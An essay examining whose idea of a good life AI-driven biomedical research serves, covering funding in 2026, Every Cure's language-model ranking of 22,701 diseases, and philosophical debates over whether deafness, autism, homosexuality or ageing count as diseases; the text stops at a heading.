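# Whose conception of a good life should AI-accelerated biomedicine optimize for?

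## How AI came to influence what medicine works on

Anyone who asks an AI system to reduce disease has to specify which conditions count as diseases. Including cancer is uncontroversial, but including deafness or Down syndrome is disputed. If nobody specifies whether to include them, the system will use the classifications already in its training data and reference databases, which people made, probably years ago and for another purpose.

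AI has come to influence research priority setting, which means deciding which conditions and questions get money, researchers and computing power. Governments, charities and drug companies have set these priorities for as long as they have paid for research. A committee can do this without stating its criteria for what matters, but people who build a ranking program have to write criteria down or leave them to be determined by the program.

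A conception of a good life is hard to write down because people disagree about which conditions medicine should cure or prevent. Many deaf people who grew up signing think of themselves as a linguistic minority and don't want a cure. Others, especially those who lost their hearing late in life, would like it back. Down syndrome comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21 and causes some degree of intellectual disability, often with heart defects. Many doctors and prospective parents think it should be prevented, while many people who have it say their lives go well, and many of their families agree.

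Some of the disagreement is about words. A trait is any characteristic of a body or mind, such as eye colour. An impairment is a bodily or mental difference that limits some function, such as ears that do not pick up sound. Disability is the disadvantage that goes with an impairment, and people dispute whether the body or society causes it. For example, a deaf person at a lecture with no interpreter is worse off than the rest of the audience, and people can attribute this to the person's deafness or to the lack of an interpreter. Disease, in ordinary use, is a condition that harms the person who has it and that medicine ought to prevent or treat, though philosophers have rival theories of what makes a trait a disease. Contested conditions, such as deafness and autism, are traits that some people consider diseases and others consider human differences.

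The words depend on a conception of a good life, which is a view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Someone who thinks a good life needs a wide range of abilities will probably want deafness on the list, while someone who thinks it consists mainly of close relationships and worthwhile projects may wonder why hearing should count for so much.

### From answering questions to ranking diseases

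For most of the history of scientific AI, researchers have used it to answer questions that scientists set. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, begins with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, does the same kind of job on a much larger scale, and its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. King points out that people generally supply the problem, training data and measure of success for predictive models like this.

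Newer systems can plan and carry out many steps on their own, but a person may still choose the disease. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a system with five specialised agents, for diseases, biological pathways, molecules, proteins and safety. Its developers asked it to find existing drugs that might work against spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that wastes the muscles.

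A system has more influence when it proposes the hypotheses. In 1986 Don Swanson showed that combining separate bodies of published work could produce new ones. He linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, when no publication had connected the two. The robot scientist Adam later formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and revised its estimates of how likely they were. Google's Co-Scientist, also in King's survey, uses several agents to generate, criticise, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. In November 2026 the funder Cancer Grand Challenges committed $10 million to AI "co-scientists" for cancer research, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer Grand Challenges awards $10M to research team* (2026). The plan is for agents to narrow an "incredibly large combinatorial universe of cancer questions". People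 chose cancer as the field, but the order in which a program ranks the questions could decide whether a common tumour or a rare one gets attention first.

Ranking diseases is the newest use of AI here, and so far a rare one. The nonprofit Every Cure used a language model to score 22,701 diseases for unmet medical need (Sharp, Fragola and colleagues, 2026, *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*). King argues that science suits AI partly because a system working on a scientific problem needs little knowledge of the world outside it, including politics. That seems right for protein shapes and yeast genes but wrong for ranking diseases, because deciding whether deafness belongs above or below migraine requires knowing a good deal about how people live and what they want.

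People still make most of the final choices. King thinks they remain better than machines at spotting questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the country's main funder of medical research. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) that AI will not replace scientific judgement or peer review. That is a statement of intent, though, and a reviewer who picks from a machine's shortlist has less freedom than one who starts without a shortlist.

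AI can also shift the research agenda without ranking anything, because funders favour problems it can help with. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to identify which of 58,746 NIH projects from 2025 gave AI a substantial role. It flagged 9,363, or 15.9%, and these had 13.4% more funding than the rest. Cancer, ageing and mental health received 50.1% of the AI funding, while research on health disparities, the gaps in health between social groups, received 5.7%. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute this concentration partly to the large public datasets and commercial partners that the favoured fields already have. The figures alone can't show that AI pulled money toward those fields, because the NIH spends heavily on cancer and ageing anyway. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it works against any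 condition that few people have collected data on.

### The money in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company that makes ChatGPT, is the clearest case of a technology donor choosing a disease. It planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on disease, came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation aligned with effective altruism. Members of that movement try to do the most good they can with their resources.

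The foundation's first science programme, which began in April, is for Alzheimer's disease. Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer's*, wrote that the disease kills millions of people, burdens families and still defies much of medicine, and that the foundation was finalising more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. By September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) had added a further reason in *Public Data for Health*, describing Alzheimer's as a disease "affecting many families where we believe AI can help" scientists to develop better treatments. Unlike the number of families affected, whether AI can help is a fact about the tools and has no bearing on how bad the disease is to live with.

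Mahajan and Trefethen were announcing a second programme, with more than $125 million in grants for scientific data that researchers everywhere can use. One grantee, OpenADMET, will produce data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, since problems with either often make drug candidates fail. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs. A group at the University of North Carolina will measure what tumours display on their surfaces, to help people design personal cancer vaccines. Grants like the first two don't tie the foundation to a particular disease, but they do favour drugs over other remedies, because the data will mostly help people who make drugs.

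Governments are spending more on AI for science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out a programme across more than 15 federal agencies. The $5 billion is for all of science, including the power grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. The challenges listed under longer and healthier lives are childhood cancer, drug discovery, veterans' health and the root causes of chronic disease. The NIH put its spending on the biomedical challenges at more than $1.2 billion, including money already obligated for 2026 and plans for 2027. The White House also published a report on American science at the same time, which recommends moving federal money away from universities and toward AI-powered research systems and individual scientists, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

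Private fortunes matter here because a donor can choose a cause without asking a legislature or a review panel. *Biomedical philanthropy promises dramatic expansion and AI focus* (2025), a news story in *Science*, reported that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, would make science its core mission. According to *The Age of Programmable Biology* (2026), by the investor Peter Diamandis, the initiative's Biohub joined the NIH, the Department of Energy, Google DeepMind and others in October 2026 in a $1.8 billion effort to generate biological data for AI. When public and private money fund the same project, it is harder to tell who made which choices. *The Problem with Billionaire Science* (2025), in *Scientific American*, warned that science may have to rely more on wealthy patrons, whose projects don't always succeed.

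Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis said in April 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in a decade or so. In August 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. In *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, the drug researcher David Pearlman (2026) compared the two forecasts and remarked that the date was no closer after sixteen months. In November, Amodei told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible.

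If Lauterbach is right, research capacity will stay scarce and some patients will wait decades, so the most important value judgement is how to order the list. If Amodei is right, nothing on the list will wait very long, so the order hardly matters. The most important judgement is then what belongs on the list, because a trait included by mistake could be gone within a generation.

### Where value judgements enter

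The choice of which conditions to target is the first point at which values come in. Amodei's list includes mental illness, and the letter to investors from Anthropic's founders adds rare genetic diseases. Psychiatrists' diagnostic manuals include autism, and some inherited forms of deafness are rare genetic conditions, so a literal reader would put both on the list, whether or not anyone at Anthropic had them in mind. The term "chronic disease" in the White House's programme is equally vague.

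Ageing is a bigger case. In *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone*, the science writer Andrew Steele (2026) complains that technology billionaires spend millions on odd longevity treatments for themselves while more promising research on ageing goes unfunded. Most people regard growing old as part of life. If it is counted as a disease, it is the most common one, and it will far outrank nearly everything else in a ranking by numbers affected. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who wants people to embrace the idea that they may never die, told Axios, "that means we have a different value system" (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Biohub partners up in bid to map cells*).

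Each condition on the list then needs a weight. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) measures what the life sciences have done for human welfare by "lives saved, suffering prevented, and years gained". Few people would object to any of these measures, but they can give the same condition very different weights. Deafness scores close to zero on lives and years. Its score on suffering depends on whom one asks, and on whether the loneliness of a deaf child in a family that does not sign counts as suffering from deafness. The OpenAI Foundation's third area of work on disease is for conditions with high mortality and little funding. That criterion may well be right, but it is a judgement about what matters, and it excludes most lifelong impairments before anyone has argued about them.

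After choosing a disease, a funder must also choose a remedy, which rankings of diseases tend to leave out. For deafness, a funder could pay for genetic screening of embryos, gene therapy, hearing aids and interpreters, or schools and workplaces where people sign. These options range from preventing or curing deafness to supporting deaf people or changing society, and a person who welcomes one may find another insulting. The measure of success can determine the choice without anyone noticing. If a program counts cases of Down syndrome, a fall in births after prenatal screening looks like progress, while surgery that helps people with the condition live longer raises the count. Even for Alzheimer's, a disease hardly anyone defends, the remedy is a choice. The OpenAI Foundation says it will first concentrate on mapping disease pathways, finding biomarkers (measurable signs of the disease in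 the body) and personalising treatments. Trefethen's reasons included the burden on families, which paid carers would also lighten, and would do so sooner than this research.

Finally, someone has to decide who may object, and at what stage. Peer reviewers can reject a grant proposal, but they usually see it after the funder has picked the disease. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta urged OpenAI to consult communities extensively as it shaped its grant making. The board was concerned with how AI affects those communities, which is different from asking deaf people or the parents of children with Down syndrome what medicine should work on. A deaf person who thinks deafness should come off a list of diseases has to know the list exists and be able to complain to someone who can change it.

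Proposals for handling these judgements fall into three broad types. Aggregation combines the interests or preferences of everyone affected into a single ranking, so a large benefit to many people can outweigh the objections of a few. Deference gives the value judgement to another person, group or institution with a claim to make it, such as people who live with a condition or a public assembly. Pluralism acts on several conceptions of a good life at once, for instance by funding both a cure and ways to live better without one, and leaves open which conception is right.

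## An AI ranking of 22,701 diseases, step by step

Every Cure, the nonprofit that scored 22,701 diseases for unmet medical need, looks for new uses for existing drugs. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, was in his mid-twenties when he developed Castleman disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes. He became so ill that he received last rites. He then helped find his own treatment, a drug originally meant to stop the body from rejecting transplanted organs, according to 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* (2026).

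Other patients may also have diseases that could be treated with drugs already sold for something else. There are too many combinations of drug and disease for people to check, so Every Cure uses AI models to score them. This produces more promising leads than anyone can follow up, so the organisation has to decide which diseases to prioritise.

### Scoring drugs against diseases

Every Cure's pipeline, MATRIX, starts from a knowledge graph, a network that links things such as drugs, diseases, genes and proteins by their known relationships. Machine-learning models learn how drugs connect to the diseases they already treat. They then look for similar connections between every other drug and disease and score each pair from 0 to 1, according to Every Cure's *Unlocking Cures for Those Who Need Them Most*. About 60 million scored pairs go to a team of physicians, according to Every Cure's *Matrix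 Project*.

A high score means that the drug might work. It doesn't measure how badly anyone needs the drug, and Every Cure warns users that the scores "indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". A drug could look very promising for warts and a little less promising for a fatal cancer, and somebody would still have to choose which use to pursue. That choice has to be very selective. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has allotted the project up to $48 million, and ARPA-H's *MATRIX* sets a target of taking at least 30 of the best opportunities into laboratory and clinical testing.

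The Unmet Medical Need Index helps make that choice. According to Sharp and colleagues, who built the index, Every Cure uses it in its recommendation algorithm so that treatments for high-need diseases reach the physicians first, and also uses it to decide which diseases get the most intensive computation. A disease ranked near the bottom is therefore less likely to get attention, no matter how plausible the drug for it is.

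### How a condition gets on the list

Both the pipeline and the index take their diseases from Mondo, an open ontology that defines each disease, gives it an identifier and places it under broader categories. In *Mondo*, Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025) describe merging 21 existing sources, with about 100,000 overlapping concepts between them, into more than 22,000 human diseases. When one of the main sources adds a term, software checks whether Mondo already has it, and the term goes in if a curator confirms that it is missing. Mondo therefore inherits many decisions about what counts as a disease from the older sources.

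Vasilevsky and colleagues describe a disease as having a cause, one or more observable features, a characteristic course over time and sometimes a typical response to treatment. They offer this description to separate diseases from single symptoms such as tremor, so it would be unfair to read it as a full theory of disease. But it doesn't include harm to the person, so inherited deafness and Down syndrome both fit it easily, whether or not either makes a life worse.

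Mondo can accommodate disagreement on most questions. Its curators keep rival names for the same disease and let one disease sit under several categories, so diabetes is both a disorder of the pancreas and a disorder of glucose metabolism. They call this classification "pluralistic". But they have to decide whether each entry is a disease or not. To do so, they consult the literature, specialists and sometimes patient advocacy groups, and they record the discussion on a public website where anyone with a free account can comment. A deaf person who thinks deafness should come off the list could object there, but she would first have to know about Mondo, and she would be arguing mostly with clinicians, geneticists and data specialists.

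Every Cure adapts Mondo, in which some entries, such as "hereditary disease", are too broad for a drug to target and others differ from their neighbours only by a mutation. Every Cure's *Diseases List* describes how people sort the entries by hand into broad groupings, clinically recognised diseases and subgroups. An entry counts as clinically recognised if both a physician and a patient with the diagnosis would recognise it, as they would Alzheimer's. This tests familiarity, and someone deaf from birth will recognise the word "deafness" but may still deny that it names a disease. Every Cure acknowledges that "the definition of what is a disease is a very complex issue" and presents its labels as a way to navigate the catalogue.

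Every Cure's *Disease List Entry (schema class)* then defines several dozen more fields for each entry. Two record whether a medical expert has manually included or excluded the condition. Others mark entries that correspond to something "rather than a proper disease", such as genetic susceptibilities and paraphilic disorders, which involve atypical sexual interests. Psychiatrists diagnose paraphilic disorders, so somebody has already made a judgement about a disputed category. The schema has no similar flag for contested conditions.

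A language model fills in several of the remaining fields, including the medical speciality, whether a treatment exists and how many QALYs people lose to the condition. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life multiplied by a score for its health-related quality. The tag is therefore partly an estimate of how bad the condition is to live with. Every Cure invites people to report mistakes in these fields, and a table this large will have some odd entries. For example, the sample rows in its documentation put partial colour blindness under psychiatric disorders in one grouping and under nervous system disorders in another. Every Cure uses such groupings to test its models and organise searches, so this odd entry wouldn't change how much need the index assigns to colour blindness.

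### From eleven scores to one rank

For the index, Sharp and colleagues scored and ranked every human disease in Mondo, including the broad groupings that Every Cure excludes when it looks for drug targets.

The ranking uses 11 criteria in three categories. A language model gives each disease a whole number from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with 5 meaning the greatest need. A disease's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight.

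| Category | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patient suffering | How common the disease is | 0.25 |
| | Duration | 0.5 |
| | QALYs lost | 0.75 |
| | Five-year mortality | 1 |
| Standard of care | Whether treatment modifies the disease | 1 |
| | Side effects of treatment | 0.75 |
| | Route of administration | 0.5 |
| | Frequency of administration | 0.25 |
| Accessibility | Cost to patients | 0.25 |
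| | Robustness of supply | 0.25 |
| | Regulatory barriers | 0.25 |

These weights produce totals from 5.75 to 28.75. Mortality can change a disease's total by up to four points, QALYs lost by up to three, and prevalence by only one. A disease with ten patients in the world can therefore outrank one with ten million if it is slightly deadlier. Sharp and colleagues intended something like this, because Every Cure wants to find rare, severe diseases that lack good treatments. They call the weights subjective and expect other organisations to choose their own. A health ministry trying to help as many people as possible would probably give prevalence far more than a quarter of the weight of mortality.

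The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and is now several generations old. It was prompted to answer as a medical doctor and professor of epidemiology and to return only the number. Getting the wording right took an average of about seven attempts per criterion. The final run produced almost 250,000 scores in about an hour. The whole exercise cost about $120, or roughly half a cent per disease.

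Many of the results look sensible. Parkinson's disease, which has several approved treatments, scores 18.5, while multiple system atrophy, a related disease that doctors can do much less to treat, scores 23.25. Timothy syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes life-threatening heart rhythms and often appears in infancy, scores 24.25 and ranks 959th. Lown-Ganong-Levine syndrome, a heart condition that often causes no symptoms, scores 11.75 and ranks 21,935th. Few physicians would know both syndromes by name, so a rough guide to which is worse would save them time.

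### Checking the model against experts

To test the scores, three of the paper's authors (a physician, a pharmaceutical scientist and a specialist in biomedical informatics, all at Every Cure) picked 40 diseases. Two of them independently scored all 40 on every criterion, and their scores were within one point of each other about 95% of the time. The third helped settle the larger differences. The team then split the diseases at random, using 30 to refine the prompts and holding back 10 to test the final versions.

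A prompt passed if the model's average score was within one point of the experts' average and its scores were about as spread out as theirs. All 11 prompts passed on the 10 held-back diseases. On the other 30, only the side-effects prompt failed, perhaps because the model scored the harms of the disease instead of those of its treatment.

Sharp and colleagues emphasise rank correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of diseases. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' was 0.845 for mortality and 0.822 for QALYs lost. Both are high, but they probably overstate the agreement a little, because the team had used 30 of the 40 diseases to refine the prompts.

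The correlation for whether treatment modifies the disease was 0.037, which is practically no relation. This criterion has the same weight as mortality, so it can affect a disease's rank just as much. It passed the earlier test because that test compared averages. On the held-back diseases, the experts averaged 3.3 and the model 3.0, but across all 40 diseases, the model's score for a disease differed from the experts' by about 1.4 points on average, a large error on a five-point scale.

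Sharp and colleagues judged the scores good enough to use partly because, they write, no criterion had both a low correlation and a significant difference between the model's scores and the experts'. Their own results seem to contradict this. Frequency of administration had a correlation of 0.045, and its difference was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.034). This criterion has a small weight, so the practical damage is small. The weak result for disease modification matters much more, but 40 diseases are too few to tell how far it distorts the full ranking.

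The result for QALYs lost is better but harder to interpret. The 40 diseases range from common warts and hay fever to pancreatic cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Almost anyone with medical training would rank these in roughly the same order, so agreement over such a wide range is weak evidence about closer, more disputed comparisons, such as deafness against migraine. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, is the clearest example of a contested condition among the diseases that Sharp and colleagues name.

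The model also rated QALY losses higher than the experts did, by 0.8 points on the 30 diseases and 0.6 on the 10. The ranking would stay the same if the model overrated the losses from every disease equally, but lifelong impairments would rise if it overrated their losses more than others. A test with so few lifelong impairments would be unlikely to detect that difference.

Using experts as the standard has a deeper problem, because the experts consulted medical papers, clinical guidelines and disease databases, and GPT-4o learned from similar text. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and note that the medical literature tends to reflect existing health priorities. This isn't too worrying for mortality, because deaths can be counted and estimates checked against a registry. But QALYs lost depend partly on a judgement about how good life with the condition is. When a model trained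 on medical writing gives the same answer as medical experts, that is very little evidence that the judgement is right.

Patients and relatives have the strongest claim to know, but nobody took part in that role, either in scoring the diseases or, as far as the paper records, in choosing the weights. Fajgenbaum, the paper's last author, is a patient, but his disease nearly killed him and few people would defend it as a human difference. Every Cure does use input from patients when it narrows down the matches, and promises to involve advocacy groups at each step of developing a treatment, but by then the index has already affected which diseases they discuss.

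### Deafness, autism and Down syndrome in the data

The catalogue lists contested conditions without marking them as contested. Human Cell Atlas' *All terms in MONDO*, a listing from an international project to map human cells, includes "hearing loss, autosomal dominant 74", one of many numbered genetic forms. Every Cure's rules would presumably class it as a subgroup of a recognised disease, some broader form of inherited hearing loss. The listing also includes susceptibility to autism, which Every Cure's schema would flag as something other than a proper disease, but only because it describes a genetic risk. The flag doesn't settle whether autism itself is a disease. INCLUDE, a research project on Down syndrome, uses Mondo to standardise the disease information in its data.

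Autism comes up once more, in the comparison of the two heart syndromes. Sharp and colleagues write that people with Timothy syndrome suffer far more, and they list "autism-spectrum features" among the reasons, alongside heart defects and high mortality. The heart problems alone would justify the high score, but an autistic reader might reasonably ask why autism is included as a reason to think somebody suffers.

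The article gives no score for deafness, autism or Down syndrome, but the formula shows roughly how they would score. A lifelong, nonfatal trait gets the lowest score for mortality and probably the highest for duration. If no drug changes it, it can also gain up to four points for disease modification, as much as a deadly disease gains over a harmless one. The formula doesn't consider whether people with the trait want a drug. The standard-of-care criteria are about drugs and how patients take them, so good interpreters or schools that teach in sign language wouldn't count as meeting the need.

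A disease's rank then depends heavily on its score for QALYs lost. If the model gives deafness a 4 and a deaf person would have given it a 2, the totals differ by 1.5 points. The two heart syndromes are 12.5 points and about 21,000 places apart, so a difference of 1.5 points corresponds to roughly 2,500 places on average.

The consequences are probably small in For Every Cure's own work. A disease with a high need score is not pursued unless an existing drug also looks plausible, and no existing drug is likely to remove an extra chromosome. The organization's rule for which diseases are in scope is more troubling. It covers severe, undertreated diseases "leading to premature death, short lifespan or disability", which assumes the disputed view that the disease causes the disability. Sharp and colleagues also recommend their method to governments, universities and other funders. Some of those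 could pay for gene therapy or prenatal screening, and a high rank for deafness would matter much more in their decisions.

### The case for ranking this way

Sharp and colleagues have a good case for building the index. They point out that funders had no systematic way to compare need across all diseases. Existing databases often leave out rare diseases or have little data on them, and measures of total disease burden favour common ones. Someone with a disease that affects a few hundred people has little chance of getting a committee to notice it. The index at least gives that disease a rank, and when treatments change, Every Cure can rerun it for about the price of a textbook. Newer models would probably also make fewer factual mistakes, such as scoring "epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome" as ordinary epilepsy.

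They also argue that the method is transparent, which is true of the criteria and weights. A critic can work out how many points a disease gains for lacking a drug, but can't do the same with a grant committee's private preferences. The individual scores are harder to inspect because the model returned only a number each time. Sharp and colleagues suggest having it write out its reasoning first. That would help people catch cases where it has confused two diseases, and might reveal assumptions about living with a condition.

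Users can also change the weights. A related project, Penn Medicine's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project*, built a public dashboard that also allows this, after its developers decided that a fixed ranking could not suit everyone's priorities. Its users can, for instance, give medical need more weight than economic feasibility.

This flexibility helps with disagreements about what matters across all diseases, such as whether to favour rare ones. It helps much less with contested conditions, because each weight applies to every disease. Someone who objects to the QALY score for deafness could set the weight for QALYs to zero, but the ranking would then also leave out most of what makes depression so bad. To treat deafness differently, a user would have to change its score or remove it from the list, and would first need a reason to think deafness is a different kind of case from depression.

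## What makes a trait a disease

Philosophers who try to define disease disagree mainly about how much depends on facts about the body and how much on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* calls the two camps naturalists and constructivists. Naturalists think a disease involves a malfunction in the body or mind that scientists can discover. Constructivists think people first decide a condition is bad and then blame a bodily process for it. If the naturalists are right, someone who wants to treat deafness differently from depression could look for a biological difference between them, and an AI system with enough data might find it without information about anyone's values.

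### Boorse and the typical body

The philosopher Christopher Boorse developed the most influential naturalist account of disease. Schramme (2014) wrote in *Christopher Boorse and the Philosophy of Medicine* that philosophers of medicine must now either work within this account or explain why they don't.

Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, defined a disease as a state that interferes with one or more biological functions. On his account, living things pursue goals, the highest of which are survival and reproduction, and the function of a part is what it typically contributes to those goals in members of its species. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Boorse compared a healthy body to a 1965 Volkswagen in perfect mechanical condition, which means only that the car matches its designer's specifications. A better carburettor might improve the car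 but not its mechanical condition. Likewise, a sixth sense wouldn't make a person healthier.

Boorse's best argument is that medicine and biology already seem to use the word "disease" this way. Biologists study the diseases of fruit flies without assuming that healthy flies are a good thing. Being ugly may be bad for a person, but it isn't a disease. Flat feet are a disease in Boorse's sense, even when they benefit a conscript by keeping him out of a war.

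Under Boorse's later, more exact definition, a part is diseased if it functions more than a certain distance below the average for the relevant group of people. The comparison is relative to sex and age, according to the abstract of his *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014) on PhilArchive. He accepts that the cutoff distance is a matter of convention.

The choice of comparison group is harder to defend. A woman born deaf hears far less than the average woman her age, but her hearing is normal for people born deaf. Boorse would reply that sex and age are natural divisions of the species and deafness is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma objects that choosing the groups always requires a value judgement. She has a point, because the gene variants behind inherited deafness are natural too. Boorse needs another reason to compare people by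 age but not by those variants.

### Adding harm

Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about psychiatry, keeps the requirement of a malfunction and adds harm, calling a condition a disorder only if it is a "harmful dysfunction". *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* gives his full definition, which requires that some internal mechanism be unable to do what it evolved to do and that the condition harm the person by the standards of their culture.

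Requiring a dysfunction stops people from calling whatever they dislike a disease. The nineteenth-century physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that American slaves who ran away had an illness called drapetomania, and Wakefield can answer that nothing in them had malfunctioned. In an example from *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, the requirement also distinguishes a reading disorder, in which a mechanism fails, from illiteracy in someone who was never taught to read. Requiring harm excludes trivial malfunctions. Wakefield objects that on Boorse's account one dead cell would count as pathological, though it makes no difference to anybody's life.

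It is often hard to know what a mental mechanism evolved to do, and some mechanisms may be by-products of evolution that have no function to lose. Harm is also a problem, because how much suffering counts as pathological varies between cultures and periods, as *What are Mental Disorders?* points out. A deaf man who grew up in a hearing family and now lives among signers belongs to two cultures that may disagree about whether deafness harms him, and Wakefield's definition doesn't specify whose standards apply.

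### Disease as a state people disvalue

On the normative view, whether a condition is a disease depends mostly on values. Rachel Cooper, for instance, defines a disease as a condition that is bad to have and that people judge to need medical attention. The best evidence for this view is medical practice. For example, blood pressure varies continuously, and doctors diagnose hypertension above a certain level even when no clear malfunction separates the people on either side of it. They presumably choose the level at which treatment seems worthwhile.

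Many bad things aren't diseases. Poverty makes people worse off, and perhaps so does having no sense of humour. The philosopher John Harris proposed that a disorder is a harmful condition that emergency room staff would be negligent not to fix if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken literally, this would require them to teach immigrants the local language. Defining disease as whatever doctors treat with drugs or surgery doesn't work either, because doctors prescribe contraceptives and pregnancy isn't a disease.

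Shane Glackin thinks normativists needn't worry about this. He argues that they can justify treating a condition as medical just by saying that doing so is morally right. That is consistent, but it makes the account useless for drawing up a list of diseases. An AI system would have to work out what people ought to do about deafness before it could classify deafness as a disease or not.

The social model is about disability, not disease, but its supporters share the constructivists' suspicion of the word "normal". In 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaign group, defined disability as the disadvantage that society causes by taking little or no account of people with physical impairments. The best argument for the model is that the same impairment can be a large disadvantage in one place and a small one in another. A wheelchair user can work on the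 tenth floor of a building with a lift but not on the second floor of one without. Ron Amundson went further, arguing that dividing human variation into normal and abnormal has no firmer basis than dividing people into races.

Chronic pain is the hardest case for the social model, since it would hurt even in the most accommodating society. The campaigners also assume in their definition that impairments exist, so a supporter can agree that deafness is an impairment and even that medicine may treat it. The model therefore matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding what counts as a disease. A funder who accepts it has a reason to pay for interpreters before gene therapy, whether or not deafness is listed as a disease.

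### Homosexuality and the decision of 1973

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its diagnostic manual in 1973. Constructivists and naturalists both cite the decision as evidence for their view. Constructivists point out that psychiatrists had made no new discovery, and that activists won by arguing that the diagnosis rested on offensive moral views. Naturalists reply that the activists got psychiatrists to see that they had broken their own rules by diagnosing a disorder without good evidence of a malfunction.

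Two years later, Boorse took neither side. He argued that one normal function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction, so homosexuality might count as a disease in his sense. But he thought the only good reason to want typical desires would be that they made a person happier, and someone would have to show that they did. Otherwise, homosexuality would be "a disease which is not an illness".

Many readers will find even that insulting. Still, Boorse's position has an advantage over the naturalists' history, which makes the decision depend on future biological findings. If a geneticist discovered a mechanism that usually directs desire toward the other sex but not in gay people, that would be no reason to bring back the diagnosis.

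Wakefield's definition gives odd results here if there is such a mechanism. A gay man would have a disorder in a country that regards his life as harmed, but would no longer have it if he moved to a country that doesn't. The normative view seems to imply that homosexuality really was a disease until enough people changed their minds, but most people who now reject the diagnosis would say it was always a mistake. The social model handles the case most easily, since gay people's disadvantages came largely from laws, employers and families.

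A language model trained only on psychiatric writing from before 1973 would probably list homosexuality as a disease, and could cite many experts in support. Using the latest edition of the DSM would avoid that error, but not necessarily others. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* counts six definitions of mental disorder in the manual between 1980 and 2022.

### The dispute over old age

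The World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record illnesses and causes of death. Statisticians adopted the first international version in 1893, according to *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* (Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, 2022). For the eleventh edition, the organisation proposed replacing the entry for "senility" with one for "old age".

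Some researchers had wanted ageing in the classification for years. Zhavoronkov and Bhullar (2015), in *Classifying aging as a disease in the context of ICD-11*, argued that usable codes would help funders compare research on ageing with other research using QALYs. Zhavoronkov was at Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, and Bhullar was at the drug company Novartis. The University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about “old age”* explains that companies have a commercial interest because they need an ICD code to register a new drug.

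Opponents thought the "old age" entry in the ICD-11 would make being old sound like an illness. *Old age and the new ICD-11*, a statement by Latin American geriatricians, objected that old age itself isn't a health problem for many older people. The World Health Organization withdrew the term after protests, according to *Intensive care of the very old*, and the code now stands for "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". Both sides argued largely about consequences, such as investment and stigma, so few new facts about ageing bodies could have settled the dispute.

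On Boorse's account, typical ageing isn't a disease, because he compares people with others of their own age. A memory that is normal at 85 might be a sign of disease at 30. Progeria, which makes children age so fast that they nearly always die by seventeen, is a disease because other children don't age like that. Most people use the word "disease" this way. But if age is left out of the comparison, nearly every old person has several diseases, and much of the disagreement between longevity researchers and their critics is about whether to include it.

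Wakefield would ask whether some part of the body has failed to do what it evolved to do. Natural selection has little effect on how well bodies hold up long after people have had children, so a knee that wears out at ninety may not have failed in his sense. Doctors still treat worn knees as diseased, which is awkward for his account.

Specialists have since tried to settle the matter by voting. *Defining an ageing-related pathology, disease or syndrome* (Short, Adcock and colleagues, 2024) reports a meeting of 150 experts who adopted a criterion if at least 70% agreed. They accepted that an ageing-related condition must develop or progress with age, be associated with functional decline or greater susceptibility to it, and be supported by evidence from human studies. They rejected a requirement that it predict death, partly because hearing loss and osteoarthritis often don't directly affect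 the risk of dying. Their idea of functional decline includes socioeconomic functioning, which depends on pensions and employers as well as physical health.

### Low intelligence

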